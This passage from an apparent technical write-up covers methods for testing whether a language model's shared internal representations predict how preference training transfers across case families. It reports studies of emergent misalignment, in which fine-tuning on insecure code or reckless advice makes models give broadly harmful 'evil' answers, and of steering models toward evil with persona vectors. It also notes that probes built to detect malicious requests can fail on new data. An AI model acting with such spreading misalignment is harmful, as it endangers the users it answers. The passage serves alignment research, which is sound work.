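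A high similarity shows that the two contrasts move the activations in the same way, but what they share may not be the concept. For example, Nadaf studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Nadaf computed a small set of reckless-versus-cautious directions in each of four unrelated domains, including code and sports. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.00078 for random sets. But directions for writing style overlapped even more across the same domains, at 0.801, because a formal register looks much the same in any subject.

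Nadaf therefore also measured how much the directions common to all four domains overlapped with the space of the common style directions. The overlap was 0.182, so about 82% of the shared structure was not style. In the backup example, the experimenter could compute a unit direction $u$ for apologetic tone, remove it from each family's vector with $v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$, and check whether the vectors are still similar.

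A low similarity is weak evidence that the families are unrelated. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at many points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones but could already steer the finished model. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) examined how language models respond to two kinds of shortcut cue in physics problems. The linear probes for the two cues had almost perpendicular weights, with a cosine of 0.018, and each performed near chance on the other cue. But some of the same attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, played a causal role in the response to both cues. A model can therefore use the same components to process two families and still represent the results along different directions.

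### A linear probe that works across families

For the next test, the experimenter fits a linear probe to tell wrong products from correct ones in arithmetic chats, freezes its weights and applies it to agent logs. The best metric here is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed backup gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with chance at 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't drop if all the logs score somewhat higher or lower than the chats.

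*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a linear probe that passed a test of this kind. The probe was fitted to detect the direction of cause and effect on 160 questions about real-world things. It then scored between 0.844 and 0.913 on questions about nonsense entities, so familiar vocabulary can't explain the result. However, the models' own yes-or-no answers often failed to express the same information, so passing the test doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe detects.

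A failure means the feature that separates the cases in one family doesn't separate them in the other. The model may have no representation common to both families, or the linear probe may have picked up something specific to arithmetic. Fitting the probe on several families and testing it on a held-out family helps distinguish these explanations.

False passes are common because families that look different may still share a format. In *Rift* (2026), a linear probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. All six pairings of training and test subject gave an AUROC of 1.000. But every subject used the same template to elicit the lies, and the paper acknowledges that a stricter test would change the format. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes for malicious requests had learned trigger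 words and patterns of instruction. Simple classifiers based on short word sequences did about as well, and the linear probes performed poorly on unfamiliar kinds of data.

A text-only classifier is therefore an essential baseline. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used one on XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. The linear probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. Tsatsos cautions that how much a linear probe detects beyond textual cues depends on the test set. If a text classifier trained on arithmetic chats can also detect failed backups, a linear probe with the same score adds no evidence of a shared concept.

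Pooling the families can also inflate the score. In *Confidence Without Cause*, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.820 on 15 new groups of problems pooled together, but only 0.667 and about 0.69 within the two types of cue they contained. The probe generally scored one type higher, and that type also had more positive cases. The experimenter should compute AUROC within each family.

### Control tasks for linear probes

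A linear probe with thousands of weights can also do well by memorizing its training material. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained classifiers to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same kind of classifier to predict it. The tags had no connection to grammar, so the classifier had to memorize the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

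A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network did equally well on the real task, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but was less selective, at 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be more accurate because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

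A linear probe tested on case families is more likely to memorize templates than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for a similar shortcut. Its linear probes predicted whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the true labels among activations at the same position. All 50 linear probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

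An experimenter can assign random labels to whole templates instead of positions. If the linear probe learns these labels easily, its score on the real labels may come partly from recognizing templates. If the probe does no better on the real labels than on labels shuffled within each template, it can't distinguish a failed backup from a successful one in otherwise similar logs.

Later work questioned the logic of control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based method that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The measure assumes that success on random labels comes entirely from the classifier, but each random tag depends on a word's identity, which the activations contain.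 Selectivity is therefore better for comparing layers or classifiers on the same data than as an absolute pass mark. Control tasks remain a standard recommendation, as in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals.

### Steering across families

The strongest of the three tests changes the activations and looks at what the model does. The experimenter adds the direction from arithmetic chats while the model writes a log, and checks whether it reports more failures. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale the addition to the size of the activations:

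$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, so $c$ is the strength of the push as a fraction of that length.

They used this to compare three formats in OLMo-3-7B: a description of what a character would do, a dialogue and a narrated story. They extracted a vector for evil from each format and measured its effect in all three. Without steering, the text scored between 1 and 2 out of 100 for evil. The vector from descriptions raised the score by 21.5 points in dialogues and 6.7 in stories, and the vector from stories raised it by 25.5 in dialogues. Every cross-format effect was statistically significant except that of the dialogue vector on stories, which was 3.7 points. Even the vector from stories raised the score in stories by only 5.8 points, so stories seem hard to steer with any of the vectors. A cross-family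 effect is therefore best compared with the effect of the tested family's own vector.

The weights of a linear probe are usually a poor choice for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a range of directions defined by

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary within each class. With a small $\lambda$, the formula gives little weight to directions along which cases of the same class differ widely. This makes the classes easier to separate. With a large $\lambda$, it approaches the plain difference in means. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, steering worked best closer to the difference in means than probing did, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Two families can thus pass the linear-probe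 test and appear to fail the steering test only because the experimenter reused the linear probe's weights.

Adding a strong enough vector in almost any direction will change a model's output. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at strengths that change the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. A random direction of matched strength is a further control. When Nadaf added the directions shared by the four domains to a model without harmful fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4% at the highest strength in the planned range. A random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers.

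Passing the steering test shows that the direction affects behavior in both families. The experimenter should also run it on successful backups to rule out a general tendency to apologize.

A failure means different things depending on which direction the experimenter used. If the direction comes from contrasting situations with wrong and correct products, and adding it to a log produces no admission, the model may still have a common concept of its own mistakes but not yet have learned to act on it. A better test is to steer the model on a log of a successful backup and then ask it directly whether the last step went wrong. If the direction comes from responses that admit errors, and it has a strong effect in chats but none in logs, the failure is better evidence that the behavior has no shared representation.

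### Clustering many families with ValueMap

An experimenter with dozens of families can look for groups among all of them. Liu and colleagues did this for values with a method called ValueMap. They took 266 values seen in conversations with Anthropic's Claude, computed a persona vector for each using the model Olmo-3.1-32B-SFT, and defined the distance between two vectors as one minus their cosine similarity. They then clustered the values with k-medoids, which picks $k$ of the items as centers, assigns every other item to its nearest center, and adjusts the centers to reduce the total distance. With $k$ set to four, the clusters concerned supportive relationships, rigorous work, the welfare of society, and professional and intellectual integrity.

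The algorithm always returns $k$ clusters, whether or not the data contain any. A common measure of quality is the silhouette score. For item $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The item's score is $(b_i - a_i)/\max(a_i, b_i)$, and the silhouette $S$ is the average over all items. The raw score also depends on how widely the vectors spread, which makes it hard to compare between methods. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by drawing 2,000 random partitions with the same cluster sizes and computing

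$$S^* = \frac{S - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random partitions' scores. An adjusted silhouette of 3 means that the clusters are three standard deviations better than chance. With many items even weak clusters can reach a high value, so the raw score is worth reporting too.

They chose the method by comparing five ways of representing values and three clustering algorithms on a separate set of 66 values. Persona vectors with k-medoids had the highest average adjusted silhouette, 25.5, compared with 11.8 for sentence embeddings of the values' descriptions. But sentence embeddings of example responses reached 24.5, so much of the grouping may be visible in the responses themselves. An experimenter should therefore also cluster text embeddings of the same cases and look for families of cases that are close only in the activations.

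These scores measure how compact the clusters are, but compact clusters may still be a poor guide to the effects of training. To check this, Liu and colleagues returned to the models they had trained on 49 single values and measured how well three taxonomies grouped values whose training had similar effects. ValueMap had an adjusted silhouette of 2.61. LitmusValues, in which a language model sorts values into 16 categories, had 1.62, and Values in the Wild, which is based on sentence embeddings, had 0.95. ValueMap scored highest in all eight combinations of model and training method, though in one it led LitmusValues by only 2.15 to 2.12.

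The similarities between values were much more stable across models than the clusters built from them. The similarities among the 266 values in Olmo-3.1-32B-SFT correlated at 0.82 with those in a version of Qwen-3-8B, but the two models' clusters had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match). Two similar families can end up in different clusters if they are near a boundary. Selecting test cases by their similarity to the training family is therefore safer, and clusters should serve only as an overview. The analysis should also include families for other concepts, such as admitting ignorance or declining a request, because testing only mistakes can't show whether the model separates them from anything else.

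### Whether shared representations govern fine-tuning

Grouping cases in advance is useful only if a shared representation affects what training can achieve. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this in an artificial world of 5,175 cities. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about distances, angles and other relations between cities. Each city appeared only as a code, so the models had to learn the map from these relations. The models differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data.

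Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to compute the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In the training examples, all four cities came from the Americas or all four came from the rest of the world. The held-out questions mixed the two groups. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 across models, although their final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. Most models did well on new questions of the trained kind, with a median accuracy of 0.89, whether or not they could answer the mixed ones.

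To test whether the internal map caused the difference, the researchers ran a separate set of experiments in which they added each city's true coordinates to the model's activations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Average accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The benefit therefore came from the correct geometry, not just from a fixed marker for each city.

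They also pretrained models on data that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. These models formed two separate maps, and fine-tuning could not join them. None of 30 fine-tuning runs exceeded 0.205, the threshold the researchers set for real generalization. After pretraining, extra training on statements that linked the two groups didn't help either, and none of those 25 runs exceeded the threshold. But when they trained one such model to match the activations of a model with a single map, its accuracy on mixed questions reached 0.32. Training it to match the other model's outputs left its accuracy at 0.08.

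If preference training works similarly, a behavior learned in chats may not carry over to logs that the model represents separately, even if some training examples connect the two. The seed results are also a reason to run the grouping tests on the exact model that will undergo preference training, since another model with the same loss may group cases differently. The choice of model may matter less for broad values in larger models, since Liu and colleagues found that similarities between values had an average rank correlation of 0.84 across their models and training methods.

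But passing the grouping tests doesn't guarantee transfer. Yang and Park tried to predict each model's accuracy on mixed questions from simple measures of its geometry before fine-tuning. One measure, like the cross-family test for linear probes, was how well a linear readout of coordinates, fitted on one group of cities, worked on the other. None of the geometric measures had a correlation with accuracy above 0.16 in absolute value. A linear probe for the answer to the new task did better, at 0.32, but still missed most of the good models.

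Most of this evidence comes from tiny models in a synthetic world. The researchers repeated only the activation matching in real language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In Pythia-160M, matching a better model's activations raised accuracy on questions that combine two facts from 0.222 to 0.403, while holding the model to its own earlier activations at the same layer raised it to 0.256. In Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model, blocking the directions shared by the four domains during harmful fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. But blocking the shared directions also eliminated the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so the result doesn't separate the spread of misalignment from the learning of that behavior. Neither study used preference pairs, and DPO might depend on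 existing representations to a different degree.

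## Measuring how far a held-out case lies from the training data

The grouping tests show whether a model represents failed backups and wrong products similarly. To relate transfer to similarity across dozens of held-out cases, the experimenter also has to measure each case's surface distance and model distance before preference training.

### Shepard's law of generalization

The idea that generalization falls with distance, as the learner represents it, comes from psychology. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, Shepard (1987) proposed that the probability of extending a learned response from one stimulus to another decays roughly exponentially with the distance $d$ between them, or as $e^{-d}$ in the simplest form. This distance is psychological rather than physical. For example, people see red and violet as similar even though their wavelengths are far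 apart. Researchers collect similarity judgments, or count how often people confuse two stimuli, and then use an algorithm to place similar stimuli close together in a space.

Shepard's evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli, such as shapes, colors and Morse code signals. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, using 605,019 human judgments. In one task, participants learned that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme and rated how likely the animal in another picture was to have it. After correction for noise in the ratings, the correlation between an exponential curve and the data averaged 0.96.

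The psychological space is fitted to the learner's own judgments by a method that assumes similarity falls with distance, so experiments could test only the shape of the curve. A language model's activations are measured separately from its behavior. Trained behavior therefore need not fade as the distance between activations grows, which makes the relationship worth testing.

### Surface distance

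The simplest measure of surface distance is word overlap. If $A$ is the set of words in a held-out case and $B$ the set in a training case, the Jaccard distance is

$$d_J = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"The product is 418" and "The backup is complete" share two of their six distinct words, so their distance is 0.67. The shared words, "the" and "is", are unrelated to either sentence's topic. TF-IDF, a common alternative, gives less weight to words that appear in many texts, so it would put these sentences almost as far apart as possible.

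Word overlap doesn't capture format, so the experimenter can score format with a checklist that records whether a text is a chat or a log, whether it contains digits, whether a user is waiting, and whether it is short or long. The format distance between two cases is the share of checklist items on which they differ. For topic, a sentence-embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors. These embeddings also capture some meaning, so two reports of a failure may be close even if they have no words in common. It is therefore better to report the word, format and topic distances separately than to average them. For each measure, the distance from a held-out case to its closest few training cases is a useful summary because it helps identify near-duplicates that don't belong in the probe set.

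### Model distance

The most common measure compares a held-out case with the average of the training cases. If $h(x)$ is the activation for case $x$ and $\mu$ is the mean activation over the training cases (the centroid), then

$$d_{\text{cent}}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \mu\big)$$

A centroid can be misleading if the training data form several groups. Suppose that half the training cases are wrong products with an activation of (1, 0) and half are wrong dates with an activation of (0, 1). The centroid is (0.5, 0.5). A held-out case at (1, 1) points the same way as the centroid, so its cosine distance is 0, although no training case is near it. A held-out case at (1, 0) has the same activation as the wrong products but gets a distance of 0.29.

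The nearest-neighbor distance avoids this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every vector to length 1 and takes the distance to the $k$-th closest training case:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert}$$

With $k = 1$, the case at (1, 1) has a distance of 0.77 and the case at (1, 0) has a distance of 0, which reverses their order. The method requires no assumptions about the shape of the training data.

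A covariance-adjusted distance, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how the training cases vary:

$$d_M(x) = \big(h(x) - \mu\big)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x) - \mu\big)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training activations. If the activations have a standard deviation of 3 along one direction and 0.5 along another, a held-out case 3 units from their mean scores 1 along the first direction and 36 along the second. With thousands of dimensions and only a few thousand cases, the experimenter can't estimate $\Sigma$ reliably without first reducing the number of dimensions or adding a constant to the diagonal. The measure also assumes that the training activations form a single cluster, and *Rainproof* (2022) shows that it fails on translation data that form several clusters.

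Training data varies little along some directions in which text in general varies a lot, and a large distance along them shows only that the case is not a training case. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, correct for this by subtracting the Mahalanobis distance to a broad sample of web text from the distance to the training data. They used a summarization model trained on BBC articles to distinguish those articles from CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the correction raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828. A classifier trained to separate BBC articles from web text reached 0.997, but it gave similar scores to other news and to casual dialogue. A probe needs a graded measure like the corrected distance, which placed other news between BBC articles and casual dialogue.

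Gradient similarity asks more directly what training will do. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the loss on case $x$ with respect to the model's weights. A small training step of size $\eta$ on $x$ changes the loss on another case $x'$ by about

$$-\eta\; g(x) \cdot g(x')$$

so training on one case helps the other when their gradients point in similar directions. In an idealized, infinitely wide network these products stay constant throughout training, as *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) explains, so one could compute them once at the start. In real models this is an approximation. It is also expensive: *LESS* (2024), a method that selects training data by gradient similarity, needed 48 hours on one A100 processor to compute its gradients. Liu and colleagues used a cheaper version for their values, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the activations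 at one layer, averaged over preference pairs.

Gradient similarity requires a chosen and a rejected response for every held-out case. If the chosen responses all contain "I made a mistake", the gradients may align because of those words. The measure can then predict transfer well without helping to distinguish concept shaping from output patching. Activation distances are therefore a better main measure for a probe.

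All these measures describe where a held-out case lies, but the variety of the training cases matters too. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) reanalyzed experiments in which 520 adults learned a new word from pictures and chose which other pictures it applied to. The further a picture was from the centroid of the examples, the less often people extended the word to it. But after three examples of one narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, people extended the word to 1.1% of the more distant members of the domain, such as other animals. After three varied examples, they extended it to 77.5%, though the distances differed only modestly. A probe trained on arithmetic errors alone may likewise transfer less than one trained on several kinds of error, even to cases at the same distance.

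Vera also found that distances in a randomly initialized network predicted people's choices, though less strongly than distances in most trained networks. Repeating the calculation with an untrained copy of the language model would show how much of a result depends on what the model learned.

### Varying the two distances independently

Cases with unfamiliar words and formats will often also be far from the training data in the model's representations. If the two distances rise together across the probe set, either could explain a decline in transfer. The experimenter therefore needs cases in all four cells of a table like this one, where every example is a mistake by the model. The placements are guesses until the experimenter measures the distances.

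| | Near in the model | Far in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Near on the surface | A new wrong product in a chat | A correct sum in the wrong currency in a chat |
| Far on the surface | A failed backup in a log | A missing clause in a translated contract |

A partial correlation shows what each distance adds. If $\rho_{tm}$ is the correlation of transfer with model distance, $\rho_{ts}$ its correlation with surface distance and $\rho_{ms}$ the correlation between the two distances, then

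$$\rho_{tm \cdot s} = \frac{\rho_{tm} - \rho_{ts}\,\rho_{ms}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ts}^2)(1-\rho_{ms}^2)}}$$

Suppose transfer correlates at −0.6 with each distance. The partial correlation for model distance, controlling for the other distance, is −0.17 if the two distances correlate at 0.9 and −0.61 if they correlate at 0.2. A modest probe set couldn't distinguish −0.17 from zero.

Pooling different kinds of case can produce a relationship that disappears within each kind, as can also happen with the AUROC of a linear probe. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reports that a question's position in a space of activations seemed to predict whether the model Pythia would answer it correctly. Pythia got a question and its nearest neighbor both right or both wrong 89.6% of the time, against 50% by chance. But it answered none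 of the 24 arithmetic questions correctly and 21 of the 24 factual ones. Among factual questions alone, the agreement was 83.3% against a chance level of 77.3%, a difference well within noise. The results of a held-out concept probe should therefore include the correlation within each case family as well as across all of them.

Distance in a model's activations can predict its behavior much better than distance in sentence embeddings. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on answers in capital letters, with an instruction to capitalize in every training prompt. Naming the behavior in the prompt, known as inoculation prompting, makes it less likely to appear when the instruction is absent. They then tested the models under 20 system prompts, including the training instruction itself, an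 empty prompt and a request to respond as a town crier. Similarity of activations to the training prompts correlated with the rate of capitalized answers at 0.90 in the 7B model and 0.92 in the 14B model. For sentence embeddings of the instructions, the correlations were −0.24 and −0.19. One likely reason is that an instruction not to use uppercase is close in meaning to the training instruction but calls for the opposite behavior. In a second experiment, on emergent misalignment, the gap was smaller, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 for activations and 0.67 and 0.51 for embeddings.

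### Choices that change the answer

The activation at the last prompt token reflects the whole situation before the model has written anything. Averaging activations over the response also captures what the response says. If the model wrote the response itself, the distance will partly measure the behavior the experimenter wants to predict, because an admission in a log will resemble an admission in a chat. The last prompt token is therefore the safer choice, although its activation can be sensitive to how the prompt ends.

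Averaging over tokens can also make distance depend on length. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) measured the similarity between programs in 11 languages and English problem descriptions. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the average similarity for each language tracked the average length of its programs, with a rank correlation as strong as 0.96 at one layer. The researchers restricted the comparison to programs of 200 to 800 characters, and a probe can match the lengths of its cases in the same way.

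Kwon and colleagues found the strongest correlation for misalignment at layer 16 of the 7B model, near the middle, and for capitalization at layer 27, near the output. An abstract concept such as admitting mistakes is probably best measured in the middle layers, but a behavior defined by format may not be.

**Centering.** Activations tend to share a large common component, which makes even unrelated texts look similar. Diera and colleagues found average cosines between 0.74 and 0.98 for random pairs of programs, depending on the model and layer. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), the range across 21 models was 0.86 to 0.99. The usual remedy is to subtract the mean activation of a broad set of texts. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1),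 which have a cosine of −1. Subtracting the mean of the training cases alone would not work, because the training centroid would become zero and have no direction.

Centering doesn't always help. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) checks a model's distances between demographic groups against survey data. Centering raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 when the paper pooled different types of group, but lowered it within each of the three types it tested. A result that appears only with centering, or only without it, is fragile.

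Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model to follow instructions before they apply DPO. The main distance measure should use the instruction-tuned model, because DPO starts from it. Distances computed with the pretrained model show which similarities existed before instruction tuning, but that tuning may have changed them. The pretrained model may also have had little training on the markers that separate turns in a chat, and the last prompt token is often one of these markers.

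### Fixing the measure before seeing the results

Preference training can change the distance between cases. A model that has learned to report failed backups may represent them as closer to wrong products than it did before, because both now lead to an admission. Distance measured after training would then be small wherever transfer had occurred, even if it had been large before. Yang and Park saw related changes in their models of city maps. Models with poor maps fitted the new task by reshaping their representations, and across the 278 models, those whose weights changed more tended to generalize less, with a correlation of −0.40. Kwon and colleagues took their activations from the fine-tuned models, so their correlations describe how a trained model behaves and don't show that distance measured before training could have predicted that behavior.

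Experimenters also need to choose the layer and the metric on separate data. With 40 held-out cases and no real relationship, a rank correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.16. An experimenter who tries 100 independent combinations of layer, token position and metric will find at least one correlation stronger than 0.35, in either direction, about 95% of the time. Neighboring layers give similar results, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but the strongest of many correlations still overstates the relationship.

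Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, chose their layers without this bias. They took relations that a model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with a random word. They then tested whether a model fine-tuned to answer "crab" instead of "Europe" for Paris would also answer "crab" for Munich, a held-out subject. They also measured how easily a linear probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning. They split the training subjects into ten parts, scored the probe on one part at a time, and chose its layer by cross-validation within the other nine. They never used the held-out subjects to choose anything. Across 70 relations, this measure correlated with generalization at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for the model's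 recall of the relation, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how common the subjects were in pretraining text.

Other researchers choose a layer without using the outcome. Liu and colleagues chose the layer where a value's vector steered the model most strongly, and Diera and colleagues used the middle layer because earlier work had found shared meaning there. With either approach, the experimenter can write down the full procedure before training begins.

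### A test on emergent misalignment

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used model distance to predict how far harmful behavior spreads. They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless extreme-sports advice. This gave 12 combinations of model and dataset.

The researchers drew 2,000 test prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They instructed a small model to be evil, had it answer each prompt, and kept the 822 prompts whose answers a judge model scored above 50 out of 100 for evilness. They computed each prompt's centroid distance at the last prompt token, using the model from before the harmful fine-tuning. The judge then scored the fine-tuned model's answers. Finally, they sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into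 bins of at most 20, and correlated distance with the average evilness in each bin.

The average rank correlation was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. For the same models without the harmful fine-tuning, it was −0.07. These correlations use bin averages, which smooth out much of the variation between prompts, so distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer less well. The judge's scores were also noisy, and their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.60 on 200 responses.

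The researchers report the correlation at the best layer for each setting, which inflates the result somewhat, though the correlation was also negative at many other layers. The result also depended on the distance metric. For Gemma-3 trained on insecure code, Euclidean distance gave a positive correlation at the chosen layer. The activations there pointed in nearly the same direction but varied widely in length, so Euclidean distance mostly measured length.

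Open-endedness is a possible confounder. A request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence, and open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data for the three advice datasets, which account for eight of the 12 settings. Insecure code showed no such tendency, yet the models trained on it still showed the relationship. Li and colleagues also gave four models an evil system prompt instead of fine-tuning them, and measured distance to the insecure code. The correlation averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. The average suggests that the relationship usually comes from fine-tuning, but in Olmo-3.1 the relationship was as strong with the evil prompt alone as with fine-tuning.

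In another experiment, the researchers kept the content of the training data but changed its format. For example, a warning about blood donation became a function that computes whether a person is eligible. Bad medical advice and a dataset of odd aesthetic preferences caused less misalignment when rewritten as code, and insecure code caused more when rewritten as advice. The code format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. This could be evidence for output patching, since the test questions were chat questions and format is a surface cue. But the code versions were also far from the advice datasets in the model's activations. Rewriting the data changed both its format and how the model represented it, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

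Format also affected the direction along which misaligned and aligned responses differ. Earlier work had found nearly the same direction in models trained on different harmful datasets. In Olmo-3.1, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a direction found with one training set will describe the effect of another. Nadaf's results on directions shared by four domains suggest otherwise, but Nadaf extracted those directions before fine-tuning.

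Distance poorly predicted the effect of small changes to a prompt. Li and colleagues appended random tokens to eight standard questions in 200 ways, or paraphrased each question 100 times. The appended tokens alone could change the average evilness of the answers by more than 50 points. Across three models, the correlation between distance and evilness was between −0.06 and −0.12 for appended tokens, and between −0.23 and +0.07 for paraphrases. They then fitted a direction by regression, using the 822 prompts and the fine-tuned model's evilness scores on them. Projections onto this direction correlated with evilness at 0.53 to 0.75 for appended tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. The direction does better because it captures which way a prompt has moved as well as how far. But fitting it requires results from the trained model, so it can't replace a distance measured in advance. In a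 probe, it would be safer to write each held-out case in several wordings and average both the distance and the behavior over them.

All 12 models learned by imitating harmful responses. DPO also lowers the probability of a rejected response, so whether distance predicts DPO's effects would need to be tested separately.

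## Whether the model's distances predict the spread of trained preferences

Liu and colleagues ran such a test with DPO, using 49 trained and 66 tested values. They compared whole values, while a held-out concept probe compares case families within one concept. Both test whether a trained preference spreads more to behavior that the untrained model represents as similar.

### Training one value at a time

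The 66 values come from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Each describes one kind of conduct, such as acknowledging mistakes honestly while staying composed under harsh criticism, or fixing only the code the user asked about. The researchers started from an existing list of 211 behaviors and dropped duplicates, behaviors that a single exchange couldn't reveal, and behaviors whose opposite a model would refuse to demonstrate.

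The four base models were Olmo-3-7B, Olmo-3-32B, Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-30B. Before DPO, the researchers fine-tuned each one on 19,748 ordinary instructions and responses so that it could hold a conversation. They had removed every example relevant to any of the 66 values, because those examples could have taught the models some of the values before DPO.

The preference pairs came from six public datasets. For each pair and value, a judge model estimated the probabilities that someone holding the value would choose response A, response B or neither. A pair counted as relevant to the value if the probabilities for A and B differed by at least 0.5. Of 334,610 pairs, 275,377 were relevant to at least one value. An optimization algorithm then assigned each pair to at most one value, which gave 4,000 pairs to each of 49 values. The other 17 values had too few pairs.

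No pair appears in two training sets, but a single pair can express several values. A response that admits a mistake may also be more direct than the other response in its pair, so training on a set assigned to honesty about mistakes could also teach directness. Some of the measured transfer may therefore come from training directly on the second value.

In a parallel experiment, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning. They generated 5,000 prompts for each value, along with responses that adhered to that value, and trained the base models to imitate the responses.

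### The transfer score

The researchers tested every model on scenarios that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a single definite answer on whether to prune roses before the first frost, although the right answer depends on local conditions. They generated 20 scenarios for each of 2,029 pairs of values and kept 11,188 after quality checks. A judge model scored how well each response followed a given value. A model's adherence to a value is its average score, between 0 and 1, over all scenarios that involve that value.

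Let $a$ be the adherence before training and $a'$ the adherence after. The transfer score is

$$T = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A probe can use the same formula. Suppose a model reports 20% of failed backups before training and 60% after. The score is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, because training produced half of the possible increase. If the rate had fallen to 10%, half of the possible decrease, the score would be −0.5.

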